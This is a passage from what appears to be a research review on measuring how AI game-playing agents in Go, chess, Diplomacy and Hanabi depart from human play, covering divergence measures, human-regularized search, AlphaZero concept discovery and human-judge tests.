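JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = (P + Q)/2

Jensen-Shannon divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and can't exceed ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Unlike KL divergence, it is symmetric and stays finite when an opening appears in only one of the two periods. For the earlier agent that copies people nine times in ten and otherwise plays a move D that no person plays, KL(agent‖people) is infinite, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence from people is only 0.036 nats. That is convenient for tracking openings that come and go, but it would be a drawback in a safety measure meant to react strongly to actions people never take.

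Beheim compared each year with the one before, using longer periods for the centuries with few surviving games. Because the number of games per period varies widely, each comparison used repeated samples of 100 games. The divergence spiked in 2018, then returned to its pre-AlphaGo level. Moves 3 to 5 followed a similar pattern. The effective number of openings had reached its lowest point in 2012 and rose moderately when superhuman programs arrived.

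The change after 2016 was much smaller than the one in the early 1930s, when young professionals abandoned traditional openings for radically new ones, most of which died out after the Second World War. The main families of openings stayed the same after 2016, and Beheim concludes that AI's effect on openings has been incremental.

Comparing each year with the one before measures how fast play is changing, so the divergence could have fallen after 2018 even if players kept their new openings. If every professional adopted a new opening in 2018 and kept it, the divergence would spike that year and return to its usual level in 2019. Comparing 2024 directly with 2015 would show how much of the change lasted.

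Looking only at the first two moves also misses most of what players could have learned from AI. If every professional had started to play moves like move 37, this measure would not have changed. That probably explains much of the contrast with Shin and colleagues, who found a large rise in novelty using sequences often close to ten moves long. Both results can be true if players kept the same first moves and changed how they continued.

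Beheim also argues that human and AI openings have converged, because programs that taught themselves arrived at families of openings that people already used. The evidence for this is indirect because it includes no AI games, only the fact that professionals who study with these programs still use the old families. A direct test would compare openings in AI games with those people played before 2016.

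### Dating the human reference

A policy's measured departure from human practice can shrink even if the policy stays the same. Facebook AI Research ran ELF OpenGo on 87,000 professional games from 1700 to 2018 and recorded how often the players chose the moves it recommended. Agreement tended to rise over the three centuries, with a sudden increase in 2016. Most of the earlier rise can't be due to AI, and presumably reflects players getting better. The 2016 increase suggests that players had begun to learn from programs, although Facebook AI Research acknowledges it could have another cause.

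Experiments can test whether people changed because they learned from machines or for other reasons. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attempt, which arranged players in chains of eight, where each saw the previous player's solution to a planning puzzle. Replacing the second player with an algorithm helped the next person, but the benefit soon disappeared. The algorithm's solutions could include a large loss that led to greater gains later, and people copied such solutions less faithfully.

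A later experiment had a different result. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) asked 1,155 people to collect points by making ten moves through a network. The best strategy again accepted early losses, this time to reach much larger rewards. The experiment had 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three first-generation players were machines trained on the task by reinforcement learning. Participants in later generations saw the previous generation's scores, chose one player to learn from and studied that player's solutions.

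Only one of the 600 participants in the 15 human-only populations discovered the best strategy. All 15 mixed populations learned it from the machines, and nine kept it through the last generation, whose members had never seen a machine play. Being able to choose a teacher probably helped, since 87% of participants chose the highest scorer available.

The 2026 experiment also measured how often people's moves matched the move most of the machines chose. In the generation that learned directly from machines, the odds of a match were about three times as high in the mixed populations as in the human-only ones. Three generations later, the odds were still nearly twice as high. The machines' policy was fixed, so the greater agreement came entirely from changes in what people did. The task was artificial and took most participants about 14 minutes, so the results can't be used to estimate how quickly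 a profession would adopt a machine's strategy.

Human practice also changes for reasons unrelated to machines. Beheim describes an eighth move, at the point K16, that had become popular among professionals by the early 1990s. Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the century, criticised it in 1996, and it soon vanished from professional play. A program that played K16 would look odd compared with games from 2000 but not with games from 1990.

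A score for departure therefore needs a date as well as a skill level. Go already has a reference policy that accounts for both. KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes a network, released in July 2024, that predicts human moves at a chosen rank or professional moves in a chosen year. The years go back to 1800, according to the release announcement, *KataGo v1.15.x*. Researchers could use the network to score the same move against professionals of 2015 and of 2023, much as a chess predictor can score one move at two ratings.

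Which year's human record to use depends on the question. A record from before 2016 is better for finding out what a program discovered that people had not. A current one is better for judging whether people today would find the program's play unusual, but it includes play by people who have learned from such programs, as some chess grandmasters have learned ideas from AlphaZero. A low score against it may mean that people have adopted the program's strategy.

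The older reference has the opposite problem, because it counts everything people have invented since its games were played as a departure. Researchers can estimate this effect by scoring recent human games against the same reference. If 2023 professionals average 0.3 nats more surprisal than 2015 professionals under a 2015 reference, then a program that exceeds the 2015 professionals by 0.5 nats exceeds the 2023 professionals by only 0.2.

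## Search held close to human play in chess, Go and Diplomacy

The comparisons so far measure how far a finished program's moves are from people's. A program can also use such a measure while choosing a move, and accept an unusual move only when it is good enough to justify it. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, built such programs for chess, Go, the board game Diplomacy and the card game Hanabi.

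Networks trained to imitate strong players tend to play worse than those players. The 1900 Maia, for example, falls hundreds of rating points short of the people it imitates, except in the very fastest games. Jacob and colleagues tried to fix this by adding the search that makes engines strong, without making the network's play less human.

### The price of an unusual move

The method looks for the policy q that maximises

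Σ q(a) v(a) − λ KL(q‖p)

where v(a) is the estimated value of action a, p is a policy learned from people, and λ (lambda) is a number the designer chooses. If λ is very large, the agent copies the human policy. If λ is zero, it cares only about value. For a single player who knows the value of each action, the solution is

q(a) = p(a) exp(v(a)/λ) / Σ p(b) exp(v(b)/λ)

In other words, one multiplies each action's human probability by exp(value/λ) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

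Suppose people choose action A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and A is worth 0 and B is worth 1. At λ = 1 the products are 0.9 and 0.272, so the agent chooses B about 23% of the time. At λ = 0.25 the multiplier for B is exp(4), or 54.6, and the agent chooses B about 86% of the time.

For the agent to choose two actions equally often, the one with higher surprisal must be worth λ more for each extra nat. B has 2.2 nats more surprisal than A, so at λ = 0.25 the agent would choose them equally often if B were worth 0.55 more than A.

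λ therefore directly sets the penalty per nat of divergence, but the amount of divergence also depends on how much the agent can gain by departing from human play. In the example, KL(agent‖people) is 0.07 nats at λ = 1 and 1.58 nats at λ = 0.25. If B were worth only 0.1, the agent would choose it 14% of the time at λ = 0.25, and the divergence would be 0.009 nats. Jacob and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the divergence can't exceed the range of possible rewards divided by λ. Here that limit is 1 nat at λ = 1 and 4 nats at λ = 0.25, well above the actual figures.

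### Why tree search makes a similar trade-off

Chess and Go programs like AlphaZero use Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations one simulation at a time. In each position it reaches, the search tries the move with the highest value of

Q(a) + c p(a) √N / (1 + n(a))

where Q(a) is the average value found so far after move a, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried that move, N is the total number of tries, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that the policy p considers likely. It shrinks each time the search tries the move, so a move keeps attracting simulations only if its value holds up. The program then chooses moves in proportion to how often the search tried them.

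Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020) showed in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* that these proportions approximately maximise value minus λ times a KL divergence from p, with λ close to c/√N when there are many simulations. Raising c therefore keeps the program closer to p, and running more simulations lets it move further away. In AlphaZero, p comes from the program's own games, but Jacob and colleagues used a network trained on human games, so the same search is pulled towards human play.

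Tree search penalises KL(people‖agent) rather than KL(agent‖people), which changes the solution to q(a) = λp(a) / (α − v(a)), with α chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the two-action example, the agent chooses B 32% of the time at λ = 1 and 78% at λ = 0.25, similar to the results with KL(agent‖people).

The two directions differ much more for actions that people almost never take. If people chose B once in a million times, the exponential formula would give it a probability of about 0.005% at λ = 0.25, while the tree-search formula would give it 75%. A short search would be unlikely to reach 75%, because a move with such a small bonus would probably never be tried. Jacob and colleagues found that the exact form of the penalty wasn't critical in their games, but it could matter a great deal for safety.

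### Strength and human-likeness in chess and Go

For chess, Jacob and colleagues used the existing Maia networks. For Go, they trained a network on about 73,000 professional games from 1900 to 2014 and tested it on games from 2015 and 2016. The search ran 50 simulations per move. At each setting, they also had the network with search play 1,000 games against the same network without it. The table shows the results for the 1900 Maia and the Go network, with draws counted as half a win.

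| c | Approximate λ | Chess moves matched | Chess games won | Go moves matched | Go games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | – | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| 10 | 1.4 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 0.7 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 0.14 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

As c fell to 2, the programs both became stronger and matched people's moves more often. At c = 1, they won more than 90% of their games and still predicted people's moves better than the networks did alone. At c = 0.5, they were stronger again but predicted people's moves less accurately than they did without search. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had earlier found that search made Maia less accurate, probably because their settings came from a standard engine.

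The gains in accuracy are small, but they extend beyond the top choice. With a smoothed version of the search policy, the average surprisal of human moves fell from 1.440 to 1.418 nats for the 1900-rated chess players and from 1.388 to 1.359 in Go. Since the entropy of human choice stayed the same, KL(people‖agent) must have fallen by the same amount, 0.02 to 0.03 nats. By this measure, the programs moved slightly closer to people while becoming much stronger. We can't tell from it whether they also played more moves that people would never play.

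Search probably improves accuracy because people look ahead too, and imitation networks capture this poorly. The best setting improved accuracy by 0.2 points for players rated 1100, 0.5 for those rated 1500 and 1.1 for those rated 1900. The gain also tended to be larger in slower games, where people have more time to calculate.

*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) supports this explanation with a different design. Matilda takes the 16 moves that Maia-3 rates most likely, scores each with Stockfish, and uses a small network trained on human games to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. This raised the share of human moves matched from 60.1% to 66.1% in blitz games by players rated 3000 or more.

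Carlson isolated the effect of search by training pairs of models that differed only in whether they received the engine's scores. The scores reduced average surprisal by 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900, and by 9.6% for those rated above 3000. In Go, search reduced surprisal by about 2% for professionals but made almost no difference for strong amateurs. The reduction for professionals was similar in 2014–15 and in 2025, so it can't simply be due to players memorising modern programs' moves.

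If this explanation is right, search mostly added strength that the imitated players already had. Winning 88% of games corresponds to an advantage of about 350 rating points, and the 1900 Maia started out hundreds of points weaker than the players it imitated. The comparison is rough because Jacob and colleagues didn't test their chess and Go programs against people. But these results are better evidence that search can bring an imitator up to human strength than that a policy can go far beyond people while still playing like them.

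### Diplomacy and the need for conventions

A program that trains against itself in a two-player game such as chess or Go can in principle learn a policy that no opponent will beat on average, so it doesn't need to know how people play. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and rarely win without help. They write their orders in secret and reveal them simultaneously. A unit can support another player's unit, and in the "no-press" version, which allows no messages, support orders are one of the few ways to propose an alliance.

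Cooperation of this kind depends on conventions, and many different conventions would work if everyone followed them. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) give language as the clearest example. An agent that learned to communicate by talking only with copies of itself would almost certainly not end up using English.

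Ordinary tree search doesn't work when players move simultaneously, so Jacob and colleagues developed an algorithm called piKL-hedge. It samples up to 30 likely actions for each player from a policy learned from human games. An action is a complete set of orders for that player's units. The algorithm then simulates the turn over many rounds. In each round, every player's policy shifts towards actions that have done well against the others' choices, while the KL penalty pulls it back towards the human policy. The final policy is the average over all rounds.

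In Diplomacy, a single agent played against six copies of the human imitation policy, where an agent of equal strength would score 14.3%. With the penalty weight λ at 0.1, the agent scored 21.1% and predicted human orders about as well as the imitation policy did. At λ = 0.001 it scored 52.7%, compared with 46.5% for the same search without a penalty, which also predicted human orders less well. Unlike in chess and Go, no setting predicted human play clearly better than imitation alone.

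The penalty probably helped the agent win by making its predictions of the other players more accurate. The test favoured the agent, since those players were copies of the policy that the penalty pulled it towards. In a more varied pool of agents, the λ = 0.001 agent scored 32.9% and a similar search without a penalty scored 31.3%.

Hanabi, in which players cooperate to play cards in the right order, provides the clearest evidence that agents of similar strength can differ widely in how closely they match human play. Search without a penalty matched 25.3% of human moves, and a pair of agents using it scored 20.2 out of 25. With a penalty, the match rate was 62.4% and the score was 21.6. Imitation alone matched 63.6% of moves but scored only 8.8, mostly because it occasionally sampled bad moves. When the agents always took their top choice, imitation scored 19.7 and the penalised search 22.9.

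### Playing Diplomacy with people

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues used the same penalty during reinforcement learning to train two versions of an agent called Diplodocus. They compared these with DORA, which learned from scratch through self-play, and DNVI, which started as a network trained to imitate humans and then continued through self-play without a penalty. Both DORA and DNVI drifted away from human play, so starting from human data was not enough to keep an agent close to it. Diplodocus-High, the version with the stronger penalty, kept predicting human moves well while its score improved. Developers of language models often add a similar penalty during reinforcement learning.

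Sixty-two people, from beginners to experts, then played in a tournament of 200 games. Each game had six people and one agent. The people knew an agent was present but not which player it was. Four agents played 50 games each, including BRBot, which learned the best response to the human imitation policy and had no penalty on its own moves. The ranks below are by rating among the 43 participants, human and machine, who played at least five games. The margins are one standard error.

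| Player | Games | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Highest-rated human | 13 | 25% ± 6 | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

DORA's method had produced superhuman play in a two-player version of Diplomacy, but here it scored slightly less than an equal share. One expert who reviewed its games said it didn't seem to account for human vindictiveness. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even clearly better than BRBot. BRBot's good result suggests that an agent needs to predict people to do well among them, but doesn't necessarily have to play like them.

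Diplodocus treats these as separate tasks. When predicting the players' policies, it draws λ from values between 0.0001 and 0.1, to allow for people who stick more or less closely to typical play. After the first turn, it chooses its own move with λ = 0.0001. With λ this low, an action a million times less likely than another needs to be worth only about 0.0014 more, on a scale where winning the game is worth 1. The final penalty barely restrains it, so any closeness to human play must come mostly from its training and the short list of candidate moves that training produces.

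*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, which extended the approach to the full game by adding a language model for negotiation. Cicero's human policy takes the conversation into account, so a promise of support changes the moves it predicts. Like Diplodocus, Cicero uses a smaller λ for choosing its own moves than for predicting other players' moves. In 40 anonymous online games against 82 people, Cicero's average score was 25.8%, and its opponents' was 12.4%.

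### Close to a model of people

In all these programs, the penalty measures distance from a network's estimate of human play, and search can exploit errors in that estimate. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the network gives it a probability of 1 in 10,000. If the action is worth 1 and the alternative is worth 0, then at λ = 0.1 the agent takes it 69% of the time. Its divergence from the network is 5.7 nats, below the ceiling of 10, even though its divergence from people is infinite. The penalty is therefore reliable only if the network's smallest probabilities are accurate, and those are the hardest to check.

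The games used to train the network may not all be human. Carlson found that known engine accounts and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules made up between 76% and 98% of the unfiltered Lichess data for ratings above 3000. Carlson removed those accounts, but anyone who left them in would be keeping their program close to other programs. Undetected cheating could also make engine scores look better at predicting human moves than they are.

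The penalty also applies to one move at a time. A divergence of 0.07 nats per move adds up to about 2.9 nats over 40 moves. By then the game may have reached a position unlike any in the human data, where the network's probabilities are less reliable.

The method also needs a list of possible actions. A chess program can look up the human probability of every legal move. In Diplomacy, each unit has an average of 26 valid orders, so a player with four units has roughly 450,000 combinations, and Jacob and colleagues therefore considered only 30 at a time. Because the human policy proposed those 30, even their search without a penalty chose among moves that people might plausibly make. Their comparison probably understates how far an agent would depart from human play if it could search every combination.

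## AlphaZero's chess concepts compared with human games

The measures described so far all compare moves, so they don't distinguish a program that uses a concept people lack from one that has only calculated further. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such concepts in AlphaZero's network, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best chess players.

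When AlphaZero's network processes a chess position, each layer produces numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. The network was trained without human games, yet *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that many human chess concepts can be read from its activations. That kind of study starts from human concepts, so it can't reveal ones that people don't have. To find those, Schut and colleagues needed a method that worked without human labels.

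### Searching the network for concepts

The analysis treats a concept as a direction in a layer's activations, given by a list v of weights, one for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score, v · z, for how strongly the concept is present in a position with activations z.

To find v, they used the search that AlphaZero runs before each move. They took the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and a worse line from the same position, and required

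v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t

where z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the activations after t moves of the better and the worse line. If AlphaZero's plan is to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality points the other way. Among the directions that meet these conditions, the method picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which leaves most of the weights at zero. Adding worse lines that branch off at later moves narrows the choice further.

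Layer 19 has 16,384 activations and a line of play has far fewer moves, so some direction will nearly always meet the conditions. That direction may describe nothing beyond one position. Schut and colleagues therefore looked for other positions where the same direction separates AlphaZero's preferred line from a worse one, and used these as puzzles that illustrate the concept, before applying two filters.

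### Keeping concepts that are teachable and new

The first filter tests whether a weaker version of AlphaZero, called the student, can learn the concept. The student was saved during training and chose the same move as the final AlphaZero in fewer than 20% of the concept's puzzles. Schut and colleagues trained it to match AlphaZero's move probabilities on some of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Students improved more when trained on a concept's puzzles than when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After fifty passes through a small set of puzzles, they reached a level that had taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations.

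This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. Schut and colleagues link that figure to the requirement for a student that doesn't already know the concept, so students may not have tried and failed to learn all of the removed concepts. Students who studied a concept also did better on random positions than students trained on random positions, so part of what they learned was probably general chess skill.

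The second filter uses human games. Schut and colleagues first ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network and calculated the rank of the activations, which is the number of independent directions in which they vary.

| Layer | Rank, human games | Rank, AlphaZero's games | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
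| 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games have a rank about 5% higher than human games at layer 19 and 3% higher at layer 23, so Schut and colleagues searched for concepts in those two layers. The two sets of games have almost equal ranks at the input, so the difference doesn't come simply from more varied positions. At layer 19, at least 412 independent directions occur in AlphaZero's games but not in the human ones (8,269 − 7,857). Some directions may also occur only in human games, but comparing ranks can't show this.

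Each concept then receives a novelty score:

novelty = (error when rebuilding v from k human directions) − (error when rebuilding v from k AlphaZero directions)

The human directions are k perpendicular directions computed from the activations for human games, and the AlphaZero directions are computed the same way from AlphaZero's games. A positive score means that combining the AlphaZero directions reconstructs the concept more accurately than combining the human ones.

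A concept can pass this filter and still be mostly familiar. Suppose a layer has three activations and v = (6, 1, 2). The two human directions cover the first and second activations, and AlphaZero's two cover the first and third. The best human reconstruction is (6, 1, 0), with a squared error of 2² = 4. The best AlphaZero reconstruction is (6, 0, 2), with a squared error of 1² = 1. The novelty score is 4 − 1 = 3, so the concept passes, even though the human directions account for 37 of the 41 units of v's squared length, or 90%.

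Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The four grandmasters were current or former world champions. Each attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and then attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept. A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move.

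| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakened the black king, and a few moves later White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. Without that pawn move, White would be lost. The grandmaster who studied this concept improved from 0 of 4 puzzles to 2 of 4, and described the idea as useful but "not natural". Other comments included "something new" and "hard to spot".

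The grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and 24 of 51 afterwards. Their results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. If studying made no difference and results were equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would occur about 11% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. However, the standard error, calculated in the usual way, would be at least 0.3 for any set of 8 rises, 3 ties and 2 falls with that average. The grandmasters probably did improve, but the evidence is weaker than the reported error suggests.

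It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. The weaker copies of AlphaZero had a comparison group that studied random positions, but the grandmasters had none, so they may only have learned to look for counterintuitive moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think it less likely for players who routinely search for such moves. Including new puzzles from concepts that the grandmaster had not studied would help to test this explanation. If scores rose just as much on those puzzles, the improvement did not depend on which concepts the grandmaster had studied.

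Even a real gain wouldn't show that the concepts are far from human practice. A grandmaster who can apply an idea after seeing four examples must already know most of what it requires. Schut and colleagues say that each element of the bishop concept is already known and that only AlphaZero's combination of them is new. On their research group's page, they describe the concepts as "at the frontier of human understanding", which seems about right. An idea that no grandmaster could learn would be further from human practice, but in this test it would look the same as a meaningless direction.

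### Reading human games through AlphaZero's network

Both the rank comparison and the novelty score depend on AlphaZero's network, which learned the distinctions that matter in its own games. If people draw distinctions that didn't matter in those games, the network's activations won't represent them, and human games will look less varied than they are. Researchers could repeat the comparison with a network trained on human games, such as Maia. If human games then had the higher rank, the original difference would reflect the choice of network more than how AlphaZero and people play.

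The novelty score may also favour AlphaZero because the candidate concepts came from its games. If the two sets of directions were equally good, at most about half of the concepts should pass, but 72.9% did. However, concepts extracted from any collection of games may fit that collection best. One could measure this effect with a human-to-human baseline, by extracting concepts from one group of grandmasters' games and counting how many pass as novel when compared with another group's.

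The method also tends to favor concepts that separate stronger play from weaker play. Schut and colleagues searched for concepts in positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. If the weaker version missed an idea, people might also miss it only because it is difficult. The study therefore gives some evidence that AlphaZero has useful ideas that top players overlook, but it doesn't measure how far AlphaZero departs from human play.

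### Other ways to compare chess concepts

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues started from human concepts instead in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025). They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect six concepts from the activations of a network that plays at grandmaster level without search. One concept was the knight outpost, a secure advanced square for a knight. The most accurate probes were right about 80–85% of the time in early layers, but accuracy fell to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the later layers process positions in an increasingly alien way.

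Human concepts could fade in the later layers for more ordinary reasons. Early layers are close to the raw board, so a probe could work out where the pawns and knights are. Later layers have to produce a move, and may drop information that the network has already used. The same probes could be run on Maia, a network that imitates human players. If human concepts also fade in its later layers, then the fading doesn't measure departure from human practice.

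Researchers can also look for concepts without reading activations. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) uses language models to write short programs that check a position for a pattern, such as a dangerous passed pawn. The method keeps patterns that are more common in winning positions than in losing ones, then uses them to explain why Stockfish rates one move above another. Press and Golubev tested each pattern on three groups of eight unseen positions and took its lowest accuracy across the groups.

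The best language model averaged 29.6%, compared with 3.1% when it proposed explanations directly. Answering by coin toss would average about 35%, so these patterns still leave out most of the reasons for Stockfish's choices. Fifteen titled players preferred the new explanations to the direct ones in 60% of their judgments, but the margin of error includes an even split.

Patterns written as programs have an advantage over directions in AlphaZero's network because anyone can count them in both human and engine games. The difference in frequency would measure departure from human play without depending on any player's network. But it could only detect ideas that a language model had written as programs.

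### What a language model would require

Repeating the AlphaZero study with a language model would require substitutes for several things that chess provides. AlphaZero's search ranks alternative lines of play, so researchers would need another way to rank a language model's attempts, such as whether a program passes its tests. They would also need human and model attempts at the same tasks, similar enough in length and format that the comparison doesn't just detect differences in length or format. To test whether people had learned a concept, researchers could ask them to predict where it applies in new cases, as *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes.

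The closest attempt, *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), compares language models with one another. It uses a crosscoder, a network that learns a shared set of features from which to rebuild the activations of several models. A feature that contributes much more to rebuilding one model's activations than another's is largely specific to that model. Shi and colleagues trained copies of the same base models on the same mathematics problems, either by imitating worked solutions or by reinforcement learning. Imitation produced many new features, while reinforcement learning produced few and mostly kept those of the base model.

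They also identified features that reinforcement learning had strengthened across several kinds of question, 50 in one model and 16 in the other. When they strengthened these features in the base models, the models correctly answered between 12.5% and 56% of the questions that only the reinforcement-learned models had got right. The base models had failed all of these questions before, so any disturbance could only have raised their scores. But the result fits the idea that reinforcement learning leads a model to make more use of concepts it already has. If so, a search for new directions could miss a large departure made up of familiar concepts combined in new ways, which is how Schut and colleagues describe AlphaZero's ideas.

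A crosscoder can also miss new features. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested several versions on ten comparisons where further training had changed a model's behaviour in a known way. Earlier versions found a feature behind the change in four to six cases, and a version designed to look for differences found one in all ten. Finding few new features is therefore weak evidence that few exist. The features a crosscoder finds also need checking. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which extends the method to models of different designs, recommends crosscoders only as a first step.

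None of these comparisons includes people, because nobody can record human activations in this form. The nearest substitute would be a model trained only to imitate human work on the same tasks, though it would introduce its own errors.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, looked for differences in what words mean to models and to people. They added a new word to Google's Gemma model and adjusted only the numbers representing that word until using it reliably produced one-sentence answers. When they asked Gemma for synonyms of the word, its suggestions included "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" then cut Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a separate model, from 37 sentences to 4.

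Hewitt and colleagues call such words "machine-only synonyms", but they relied on their own sense of what "lack" means to people. A person who is asked for a "lack" answer might well guess that it should be short. Giving the same request to a group of people would supply the missing human baseline.

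## Human judges of style: game agents, research and mathematics

The measures described so far all depend on counting something, such as moves, openings or activations. People can also judge whether an agent's behavior seems human, as when a grandmaster called one of AlphaZero's ideas "not natural". Judges don't need a list of possible actions, which makes this approach attractive for research and mathematics, where nobody could write one.

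### Turning impressions into a measurement

In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge must work out which of two respondents is the machine. Many later versions have judges watch recorded behaviour instead. The comparison should be blind, so that judges can identify a recording's source only from the behaviour.

When judges must pick which of two recordings shows a human, they can't call everything human, and their accuracy can be compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A rating scale records finer differences, but one judge's 5 out of 7 may be another's 3, so the scale works best when every judge rates both people and agents.

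The accuracy of judges has a simple relation to departure. Suppose a judge sees one recording, which is equally likely to come from a person or an agent. The highest accuracy that any judge could reach is

best accuracy = ½ + ½ TV, where TV = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|

TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the person and the agent have identical policies and 1 when they never choose the same action. The table applies the formula to the earlier example, in which people play A 70% of the time, B 25% and C 5%. It assumes that the judge sees independent choices from the same situation.

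| Agent | Best accuracy after 1 choice | After 5 choices | After 20 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of people | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Copy of people nine times in ten, otherwise D | 55% | 70% | 94% |
| Always A | 65% | 92% | over 99.9% |

The same agent can therefore pass a test that uses short recordings and fail one that uses long ones. If judges are reliably right 70% of the time on recordings of a given length, TV over recordings of that length must be at least 0.4. We learn much less from an accuracy of 50%, because the judges may have missed a difference that a better judge would have seen.

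Judges can even do worse than chance. A judge who expects machines to make strange moves, and sees only one move, would attribute A to a human and any other move to a machine. Against the agent that always plays A, this judge would be right only 35% of the time.

Ten judges with that expectation would agree perfectly. Researchers can measure agreement between judges with Cohen's kappa, but high agreement shows only that the judges apply the same standard, which may be wrong. Low agreement is still a warning, because it means the result depends on who judged.

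Judges should also rate real people, to provide a human baseline. If judges call an agent human 60% of the time, that is a good result when they call real people human 65% of the time, but a poor one when they call real people human 95% of the time.

### Navigation in video games

Game researchers used Turing's design well before language models became popular. The 2K BotPrize, a contest that began in the late 2000s, applied it to computer-controlled players in the video game Unreal Tournament. But human judges are too slow and expensive to consult throughout an agent's training, so researchers looked for an automatic substitute.

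*Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* (2021) tested such substitutes on characters navigating a three-dimensional game. It compared six kinds of trained classifier with human judges' verdicts. The best classifiers accurately distinguished real players from agents, but none could reliably predict the judges' finer assessments of how human-like different agents were.

These are different tasks, and a classifier can be too good at the first to be useful for the second. It might identify an agent from tiny regularities in its steering that no person would notice. Those regularities don't matter if the aim is to make a game more enjoyable, so human judgment is the right measure for that purpose. They are real differences when the aim is to measure departure from human practice, although they may be trivial. The work on identifying chess players showed that a good enough classifier can also tell one human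 from another.

The follow-up, *Navigates Like Me* (Milani, Juliani and colleagues, 2023), introduced an agent designed to move more like a person. The researchers collected hundreds of judgments online from people who watched videos of human players and agents. These judges could tell the older agents from people but couldn't reliably do so with the new one.

A result like this is stronger when each comparison rests on more judgments. If 100 independent judgments are right half the time, the judges' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 40% to 60%. A claim that an agent is indistinguishable from people should therefore include a margin of error. It should also include the length of the videos.

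Milani and colleagues also asked judges to explain their choices and analysed the answers to learn what people consider human-like. Such explanations can reveal features that researchers hadn't thought of counting. But people often can't say what led them to a judgment, and the cue they give may be a guess made afterwards. Researchers could test a cue by changing it alone. If judges say that smooth camera movement looks mechanical, for example, researchers could add slight shake to an agent's videos and check whether judges mistake the agent for a human more often.

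That experiment would also show how superficial the judgments are, because an agent that passes once its camera shakes still has the same route and plan. Typing speed or pause length could similarly mislead judges of an agent that uses a computer, so a test of its decisions would have to match these between people and agents.

### Allie's human opponents

Playing against an agent gives people a closer view than watching a video does. Zhang and colleagues put four versions of their chess program Allie on Lichess, along with Maia, and collected 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people. After each game, they invited the opponent to fill in a survey.

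Many players liked Allie. One wrote that it "plays like a human, and makes human mistakes", and contrasted these with the "absurd mistakes" of Stockfish's lowest level. That fits the earlier finding that weakening Stockfish doesn't lead it to make the kinds of mistakes weak players make.

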